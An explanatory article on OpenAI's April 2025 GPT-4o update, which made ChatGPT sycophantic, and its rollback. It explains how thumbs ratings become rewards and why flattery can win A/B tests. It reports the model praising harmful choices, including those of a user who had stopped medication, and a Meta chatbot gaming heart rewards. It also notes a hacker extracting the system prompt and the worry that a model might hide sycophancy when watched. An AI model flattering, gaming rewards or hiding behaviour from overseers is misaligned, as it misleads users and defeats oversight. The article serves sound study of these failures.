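# The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and training assistants on user approval

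## How does a thumbs-up train an assistant?

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. Its default model was GPT-4o, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce likely continuations of its input. In late April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the new version was sycophantic. In AI research, sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. OpenAI partly blamed a score it had newly added to the training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response.

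### From text predictor to assistant

After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Much of the appeal of this second stage is that nobody has to write the ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

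The scores come from several sources, known as reward signals. OpenAI says it tries to assess whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine how much correctness, for example, the training will give up for a gain in popularity. Adding a signal therefore changes the relative influence of all the others, even if their weights stay the same.

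For years the human feedback came mainly from paid annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, describes the standard method. The company hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. They wrote example answers for the fine-tuning stage, then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned from those rankings to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and its predictions served as the score in reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the output of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of GPT-3 without this training, which had 175 billion. Training on human approval can also make a model more truthful. On tasks where the answer should have stuck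 to a supplied text, the trained models made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

### The path of one click

OpenAI's post does not explain how the company turned thumbs into scores. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, describes the whole process for the company's own chatbot, Meta AI. The researchers used the heart that a user can leave by pressing and holding a response, and they present the method as one that would also work with thumbs.

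Suppose someone asks for help with a birthday message, likes the draft and leaves a heart. The heart by itself changes nothing in the model. It goes into a pool of examples, together with the response and up to ten preceding turns of the conversation. The Meta team assembled a million such examples, a tenth of them with hearts and the rest without. Hearts are much rarer than that in real use, so the team raised their share to provide enough positive examples for training. On this pool they trained a reward model, a fairly small language model altered to output a single number, the estimated probability that a user would give the response a heart.

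The team then trained the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four responses, the reward model scored them, and the chatbot learned from the highest-scoring one. Training ran for on the order of 10,000 steps, with a penalty that kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting version. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety, with weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. The team trained three versions of the chatbot, with the weight on hearts set to 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

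So the birthday click affects the chatbot only by slightly changing a model that predicts clicks. Training then uses that model to reward new responses, which no user has seen or rated. The model estimates how likely each one is to get a click, based on whatever set the hearted responses apart in the pool. That might be accuracy or a good draft, but it might equally be a cheerful tone.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a model directly on single responses labeled "good" or "bad", without a separate predictor. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) chose it for their simulations of user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They expect the choice of training method to matter little because they attribute the manipulation and deception they studied to imperfect feedback.

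### Clicks against paid comparisons

When an annotator ranks two answers to the same question, differences between questions don't affect the ranking. A user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, so the rating reflects both the quality of the response and the circumstances in which the user gave it. At Meta, heart reactions were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, and users often left one as they signed off. A predictor trained on such data learns to recognize pleasant conversations as well as good answers.

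Clicks are free, though, and they arrive all day on whatever people really ask. Comparisons have to be bought. Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data (records of which response people chose) as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks, and the buyer and supplier must first agree on an intricate document of instructions.

Ratings are plentiful only because the products are so large. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. In a Google coding assistant, *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found thumbs on roughly 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and attributed this to developers having no reason to interrupt their work. The few users who do rate are unlikely to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that 79.8% of 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude had a thumbs-up, but cautioned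 that users choose whether to rate and may favour responses that were notably good or notably bad. When Nam and colleagues looked at the tone of what developers typed, negative turns outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The two findings do not contradict each other, because programmers at work differ from Claude's general users, but a company that looked only at thumbs could easily overestimate how satisfied its users are.

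Users also rate advice when they read it, before they find out whether it was any good. Williams and colleagues add that users often cannot see what a chatbot has done. If it reports a successful booking when the booking failed, the user may give a thumbs-up before discovering the failure. Annotators have some of the same trouble, and Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets, whoever supplied them, capture short-term preferences. But annotators can follow an instruction to check the facts, and they do not bear the consequences of the answer. Users get no such instruction, and Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

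According to Williams and colleagues, a model generally has no information about the annotator who will score it, so it can only learn habits that annotators like on average. But a user's messages reveal opinions, moods and worries, and a memory feature can carry these details over from earlier conversations. Training on users' ratings can therefore reward a model for treating people differently according to what each will approve of. The distinction is not absolute, since some annotators rate their own conversations. Because of sycophancy, Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, as users always do with a thumbs button.

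### Why companies want them anyway

The most obvious reason to train on user feedback is cost. Williams and colleagues add that satisfied users spend more time on a product and that their ratings could help an assistant adapt to each person. Han and colleagues also argue that annotators apply guidelines written by researchers and may not care about the same things as users. As evidence that hearts are meaningful, they report that when the share of hearts on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that person still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for a similar rise in thumbs-up and 7% lower for a similar rise in thumbs-down. These are correlations, and returning to an assistant is a doubtful measure of having been helped.

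Users' written remarks are better evidence that users know things worth learning. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good responses and asked models to improve them, with or without a simulated user's remark about the fault. A small model repaired 77.9% with the remark and 42.7% without it; a larger one repaired 95.6% and 86.3%. Remarks from real conversations helped too, although the automatic check on those repairs agreed only weakly with human judgment. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had earlier found that learning from users' remarks improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that automated judges often overlook the corrections that feedback makes possible. Even so, users can explain what went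 wrong in a remark, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. OpenAI claims only that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which seems fair but tells us less about what a thumbs-up means.

### What counts as sycophancy

In a factual case, a user writes that antibiotics cure the flu and asks how many days to take some leftover tablets, and the assistant supplies a schedule. Flu is viral and antibiotics don't work against viruses, so the assistant should have corrected the mistake instead of building on it. In a personal case, a user plans to resign tomorrow and put all their savings into a café, and asks for an opinion. The assistant praises their courage, and everything it says could be true, but it doesn't mention rent or how long the savings would last.

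A popular definition, cited in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), describes sycophancy as favouring responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That fits the antibiotics example but is harder to apply to the café. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that covers both. Three conditions must all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a wish or a picture of themselves; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the response less accurate, weakens its scrutiny of the premise, or leaves out alternatives or caveats that the user needed.

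The last condition excludes ordinary kindness. An assistant is being warm if it tells the would-be café owner that feeling scared is understandable and then goes through the figures. Agreement is warranted when a user says that a virus causes flu, and so is a change of answer after the user produces good evidence. People will still disagree about how much harm a given omission does, and Li and colleagues have tried their test on only 48 items.

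Sycophancy also differs from ignorance. If a model tells everyone that antibiotics cure flu, it is making a factual error rather than flattering the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts a case as sycophancy only if the model answers correctly when the question is worded neutrally. It also treats praise of the user as a separate behaviour from agreement.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and A/B tests

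Developers would like to reward a model for helping people. They cannot measure that directly, so they reward approval as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Goodhart's law now refers to the idea that even a good measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it.

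Users of Meta's chatbot tended to leave a heart at the end of a good conversation, so messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The farewell merely accompanied a conversation that had gone well, and the correlation was harmless until Han and colleagues trained the chatbot to earn hearts. The share of its responses containing "bye" then rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained with the greatest weight on hearts, and that version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had given no sign of leaving.

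Companies usually try a new version on some of their users before releasing it. In an A/B test, some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares their behaviour. If the company assigns users at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. The test must be large if the behaviour is rare. Han and colleagues gave each of their three versions at least a million prompts. At one heart per thousand messages, that means about 1,000 hearts for the old version and roughly 1,097 for the version with a small weight on hearts, a gap barely large enough to rule out chance.

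The meaning of the result depends on which user behaviour is counted. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measure how people react to a model, not whether its advice was sound. If the model has also been trained on thumbs ratings, a rise in thumbs-up shows that the training worked as intended, but the rise would look much the same whether the model had become more helpful or had only learned to please users.

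## What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, and why was it released?

For the April update, OpenAI built many versions of GPT-4o and released the one users liked best. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed that choice in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI's posts cover the dates and the testing, and they mostly agree with the article.

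### How OpenAI chose HH

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had worked on consumer products at Dropbox and Instacart and wanted OpenAI to measure how people used the chatbot. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to count users by the hour, day, week and month. Turley told the reporters that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

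Engineers varied the training recipe slightly from version to version, trying to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI tested the handful of versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety with some users in A/B tests. Employees came to call one of these versions HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

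Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One member said the team thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. The team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

OpenAI describes the warning differently. It wrote on 2 May that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests, or if testers thought of excessive validation as a problem of tone. The difference matters because vague unease is easier to set aside than a specific problem. In both accounts, the people responsible for judging the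 model's manner had doubts before the release.

### What the checks measured

OpenAI had already described this fault in its Model Spec. The version dated 11 April, two weeks before the release, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). Under that section, the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question, and a user who asks for criticism should get a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user shares a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, and a reply that praises the poem without mentioning the pattern counts as a violation.

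OpenAI could have turned those examples into test questions, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company intended.

**Offline evaluations** run a model on fixed sets of prompts, without any users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and HH generally did well on them. The company later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance and a model's mirroring of its user, but had not made any of that research part of the launch process.

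The simplest kind of sycophancy is not hard to test for. A tester can ask a factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and see whether the answer changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials of US government agencies, points to sets of test questions that anyone can download.

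Inflated praise is harder to test for because a business plan has no correct grade. A tester could still submit the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the responses. Some users had already found a similar trick. Goedecke recalls in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that he advised people to pretend someone else had written their work so that OpenAI's models would praise it less.

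In expert testing, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend a long time talking with each new model. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check" and uses it to look for problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. It was the only check that picked up the problem with HH, but it produced an impression rather than a score. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than safety risks.

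A bad result in OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release. These tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with an attack, whereas sycophancy does harm by giving ordinary users the reassurance they want. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects, including suicide and health, and has not explained why those tests didn't flag a problem. They may have contained too few prompts in which someone announces a bad decision and hopes for approval.

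OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, for its most advanced models and risky new features. OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so the update probably did not qualify for red teaming.

In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the candidate models to a small number of users and judged them partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training. Flattery that earned a thumbs-up would therefore raise a model's score in both training and the test.

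Choosing one model from several candidates made the problem worse. Suppose five candidates are equally capable, but one flatters users slightly more than the rest. If users like flattery, that one will tend to win, even if all five were trained with identical reward signals. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, made a broader version of this argument during the episode. In posts quoted in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025), he called sycophancy "the inevitable result" of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, at OpenAI or anywhere else. "Inevitable" is too strong, since a company can also weigh things other than approval, but OpenAI was not doing so.

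The other measures, side-by-side choices and daily return, might have revealed a problem if people were tiring of the model, but someone who likes being praised may well choose the more flattering of two answers and come back the next day.

Rare failures are also hard to see in overall figures. If one conversation in ten thousand encourages a person to do something dangerous, the average rating will hardly move, and that person may have given the response a thumbs-up.

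### The decision to release

The model scored well in tests and pleased the users who tried it, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI says it launched the model because of the users' positive response, and that this was "the wrong call".

There was a case for the decision at the time, because a few designers in San Francisco may have tastes that hundreds of millions of users do not share, and a company that always sided with its designers would miss improvements that users wanted. OpenAI had also released updates on similar grounds before. In August 2024, it announced in its release notes a new version of GPT-4o that users "tend to prefer", but admitted that it could not say exactly how the model's responses differed. It said that measuring such changes required further research. Eight months later, OpenAI still had no measure for the most important change in HH.

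The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers the case for release in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. He argues that if experienced testers feel something is wrong and nobody knows why, the company should find out why before it launches. It might then decide the worry was unimportant, but it would know what it was overruling. Mowshowitz would go further and give the testers a collective veto, which they would lift only once someone had persuaded them. His argument for investigating first is hard to dispute in this case, because HH was a routine update to a product that already worked, and a week's delay would have done OpenAI little harm.

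Mowshowitz also wants a test for every rule in the Model Spec that a model might break. Such a test would probably have caught HH, since the Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. These tests would not catch faults that no rule covers, and testers' impressions are most valuable for finding those.

It is not publicly known who approved the release, and Georgetown Law's brief lists this among its open questions. According to the brief, OpenAI was also cutting back on safety work at the time. It cites a 10 April Financial Times report that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. The cuts may have affected the general climate, but nothing published shows that haste caused this particular mistake. The testers had enough time to notice the problem, and the company gave their view less weight than the users' ratings.

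### The release and the complaints

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, the date most accounts give for it. In its release notes, OpenAI said it had improved how the model handled memories and solved problems in science and mathematics. The company also described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model "more proactive" and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. This may be a kinder description of the eagerness to keep talking that had bothered the Model Behavior team.

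Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 26 April that Altman also conceded that it still "glazes too much", slang for being too flattering, and promised a fix. Altman therefore knew about the flattery almost as soon as the update was out, though apparently not how serious it was.

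Over the weekend, users posted many examples on X and Reddit. In one, the anonymous account AISafetyMemes wrote to ChatGPT posing as someone who had stopped taking medication, left their family, and believed that relatives were sending radio signals through the walls. In the reply, which VentureBeat printed, ChatGPT congratulated the writer on taking control of their life and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." It did not question whether the signals were real or suggest talking to a doctor.

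Another user asked about a business selling literal "shit on a stick". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the answer at length. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the title of the user's Reddit post, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into the business.

Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, sent ChatGPT a message full of spelling and grammar mistakes asking it to estimate his IQ. ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145, higher than about 98% to 99.7% of people, and added that comparing him to most people was almost an insult to his mind.

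AISafetyMemes and Whiton wrote their messages to test the model, but Georgetown Law presents the radio-signals message as a claim by a real user. Another person, who said they really had stopped their medication, posted ChatGPT's response on Reddit. The BBC's Gerken quotes it in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*: "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on the case.

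People also post the most extreme answers they get, so screenshots are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT responded this way. They do show that it could, and OpenAI did not dispute the general picture. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

In a more ordinary example, Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, asked ChatGPT to comment on ideas for an outline. ChatGPT called the material "amazing" and "a game-changer" and praised Goldman's instincts. Goldman admits enjoying this at first, but then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate.

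Goldman's change of heart may help explain how a model could win its A/B tests and then provoke an outcry. A user rating a single flattering response may well approve of it, but compliments lose their value once it is clear that every idea gets them. After the release, people could see this immediately by comparing screenshots. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

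It is also possible that most users never objected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* reported that lots of people seemed to like the new behaviour. OpenAI has published no figures that would settle this. It says it spent the two days after the rollout watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting expectations. It does not say whether the thumbs ratings, which it had used in training, had fallen by then. If they had not, the company withdrew HH because of what people were writing about it.

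### The prompt patch

OpenAI's first remedy, late on Sunday 27 April, was to edit the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users normally don't see. The company can change these instructions without retraining the model.

OpenAI did not publish either version of the prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal both, and Willison compared them. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed it to "engage warmly yet honestly", be direct, and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

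OpenAI confirmed that the sentence about the user's vibe did not cause the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The comparison had made this one sentence look like the whole cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, gave the same impression when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an "antidote". Willison believed this at first but later added a correction. Three months later, Georgetown Law was still quoting McLaughlin's remark without the correction.

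The patch was a stopgap that changed the model's instructions but not its training. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out that sycophancy learned in training is in the model's parameters and can't simply be switched off. Adler told Goldman that a company trying to stop a model from being sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy when people would notice.

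McLaughlin said only that the model should be "slightly better" after the patch. OpenAI later wrote that it had quickly reduced much of the harm, but neither gave a measurement.

### The rollback

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began to replace HH with the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. In a Tuesday post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), Altman announced that all free users were back on the old version and paying users would probably follow later that day. The old version was running for everyone by late Tuesday 29 April, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. HH had been in general use for five days at most.

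Meanwhile, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in a war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to find the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May. Willison found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the experts.

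### Which version came back?

OpenAI said in its posts only that it went back to "an earlier version" with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was from late March and that employees called it GG.

OpenAI's release notes fit this account, although they contain no internal names. In the 29 April entry, OpenAI said it had reverted "the most recent update to GPT-4o". The last GPT-4o update listed before 25 April is dated 27 March, so the restored version was the March one unless OpenAI made an unlisted change in between.

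GG was "more balanced" only in comparison with HH, since it also had a reputation for flattery. On the Sunday night, Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost the March improvements in mathematics, science and coding. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, a newsletter article written days after the episode, likewise describes the April update as a sharp increase in a trend already under way.

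Outside researchers cannot put the same questions to the versions of GPT-4o from before and after the rollback to measure what changed, because they do not have fixed copies of the two versions. Developers could use the March version through the label chatgpt-4o-latest, which always pointed to whichever model was current in ChatGPT. In its notes for 27 March, OpenAI said it planned to release a fixed, dated copy within weeks. More than a year later, OpenAI had not done so, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and the most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024.

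## How could adding thumbs-up data make the model flatter people?

OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to the combined effect of several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs ratings. It said that each change had looked good on its own, but that together they had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy down. This explanation is plausible, and there is now a mathematical account of how such a thing can happen, but OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to confirm that it happened here.

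### OpenAI's two explanations

On 29 April, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for the sycophancy. It mentioned thumbs ratings only as a way to teach its models to apply the Model Spec, and it did not mention a new reward. It also said that good qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects.

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One example it gave was the reward based on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift.

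Later accounts tend to omit OpenAI's hedges and the other changes in the update. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) attributed the problem to the thumbs buttons, though it hedged with "seemed". *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic assistants mislead novices, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to the new thumbs reward. This simplification is understandable because OpenAI described no other change in as much detail, but it presents one suspected contributor as the whole cause.

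OpenAI has not said what its primary reward signal was. It may have been a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, which is the standard method, or something newer. OpenAI also hasn't explained how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward, given that neither produces scores. Memory and fresher data may have changed the training prompts, or the responses the model tended to write before any scoring.

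It is also unclear whether training on thumbs ratings was new. On 29 April OpenAI described the ratings as a normal part of training, and on 2 May it described an "additional" reward based on them. These statements could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for example to select example answers, and first used them as a reward in the April update.

### How a reward changes what a model writes

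In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a reward makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. They assume a common training objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, called the base model.

This objective has an exact solution. Take each response that the base model might give to a prompt, and multiply its probability by exp(βr), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power βr. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

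new probability = base probability × exp(βr) ÷ Z

Here r is the reward for the response, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's responses. β is the optimization pressure. It is high when the penalty for drifting from the base model is low, so training strongly favours high-reward responses. If β is 2, training multiplies the probability of a response with a reward of 1, relative to one with a reward of 0, by about 7.4.

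In this idealized picture, training only changes how often the model gives the kinds of responses it already gives. If the base model never agrees with a particular false belief, training can't make it start. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is close to zero when the base model is confident of the facts whatever the user thinks.

By the paper's central theorem, the change in the rate of agreement equals the covariance between agreement and exp(βr) across the base model's responses, divided by Z. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement with a false belief rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(βr) than correcting ones.

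Training on thumbs-up data can make a model agree with users more even if users aren't rewarding agreement itself. They might reward a cheerful tone and have no view on the facts, but if cheerful responses are also more likely to agree with the user, training will increase agreement too. The theorem also holds for any other behaviour that can be scored, including the extravagant praise that people complained about in April 2025.

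### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user tells an assistant that antibiotics cure flu. The base model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the other 80%. The primary reward is 1 for a correction and 0 for agreement. The thumbs reward is λ for agreement and 0 for a correction. Training adds the two rewards together, and β is 2.

Without a thumbs reward, λ is 0, so each correction gets a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and each agreement gets exp(0), or 1. Multiplying these weights by the base probabilities gives 0.8 × 7.39 = 5.91 for corrections and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for agreement. Agreement makes up 0.2 ÷ 6.11 of the new responses, or about 3%. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

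| Thumbs reward for agreeing (λ) | Weight on agreeing | Weight on correcting | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.39 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 8% |
| 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20.09 | 7.39 | 40% |

In the top row, the primary reward has cut agreement from 20% to 3%, "holding sycophancy in check," as OpenAI put it. The primary reward has the same value in the bottom row, but the thumbs reward outweighs it, so the model agrees 40% of the time.

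Each increase of 0.5 in λ, the weight on the thumbs reward, multiplies the odds of agreement by e. When agreement is rare, that adds only a few percentage points, which are easy to miss in a test. Raising λ from 1 to 1.5 adds 20 points. A company that raised the weight gradually might therefore see little change at first and a large increase in agreement later.

Increasing the optimization pressure, β, can help or harm, depending on which reward is larger. Raising β from 2 to 4 reduces agreement from 8% to 3% when λ is 0.5, but increases it from 40% to 65% when λ is 1.5.

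A new signal can also increase agreement without favouring it, by weakening the primary reward. Suppose the company adds a reward for up-to-date information and halves the weight on the primary reward to make room. Agreement then rises from 3% to 8%. Even dropping the primary reward altogether would only return agreement to the base model's 20%. Agreement can rise above that only if some part of the reward favours it.

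OpenAI's explanation is consistent with both dilution and a reward for agreeing. The company wrote that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward, which sounds like dilution, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, which sounds like a reward for agreeing. Comparing the April model with its starting point would help distinguish the two effects, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

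### Average rewards and rare high scores

In the example, every agreeing response earned the same reward, but real rewards vary between responses. When β is small, only the averages matter. Agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition. A developer can check it before training by scoring a batch of each kind of response and comparing the averages.

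At higher pressure, the exponential gives rare, very high-scoring responses great weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which these responses reverse the result. Suppose, for example, that every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections average 0.5, so training at low pressure increases agreement. At β = 1, the few high-scoring corrections carry enough weight to make agreement fall.

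The opposite case is more worrying for a company that wants to use thumbs ratings. Even if responses that correct the user score higher on average than flattering ones, a few flattering responses with exceptionally high scores could still make the trained model more sycophantic, and the company would not detect this risk by comparing averages.

A similar result holds when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Agreement increases if agreeing responses are overrepresented near the top of the ranking, and the very top matters more as the number of candidates grows. Meta's chatbot learned from the best of four responses, so this version of the result is relevant to its training on hearts.

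### How raters' bias enters the reward

A reward model has to learn rewards from people's choices. Developers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to another equals the difference between the two responses' rewards.

Suppose people choose an agreeing response over a correction 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the learned reward is about 0.41 higher for agreeing. If this is the only reward and β is 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 squared, or 2.25. A base model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 36% of the time, so a fairly mild preference among raters would nearly double the rate.

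Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias by averaging these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. They prove that when people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the mean gap in learned reward between the two responses. When the choices fit poorly, the bias guarantees a gap in the same direction only if it is large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

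Raters could favour responses that agree with the user, whether the user asserts a claim or denies it. A company therefore can't remove this bias by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side, because the reward model can still learn to score agreement higher.

The learned reward can favour correction on average even when raters choose agreement most of the time. For example, suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the flattery is so crude that 99% of raters choose the correction. Agreement still wins 54% of all choices, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly below zero because the lopsided pairs have a large effect on the average.

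Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, as they always do with thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' judgments, but they have not tested this. A theorem also cannot establish how much real ratings favour flattery.

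A thumbs-up also rates one response rather than comparing two, so the results about Bradley–Terry models do not apply directly. The rule about exp(βr) still applies because it holds for a reward from any source.

### Tests on real models

Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions on factual questions with a user's doubt or mistaken guess added. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and wrongly suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

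Responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant's previous answer by asking whether it was sure. Corrective responses scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models would often have discouraged sycophancy.

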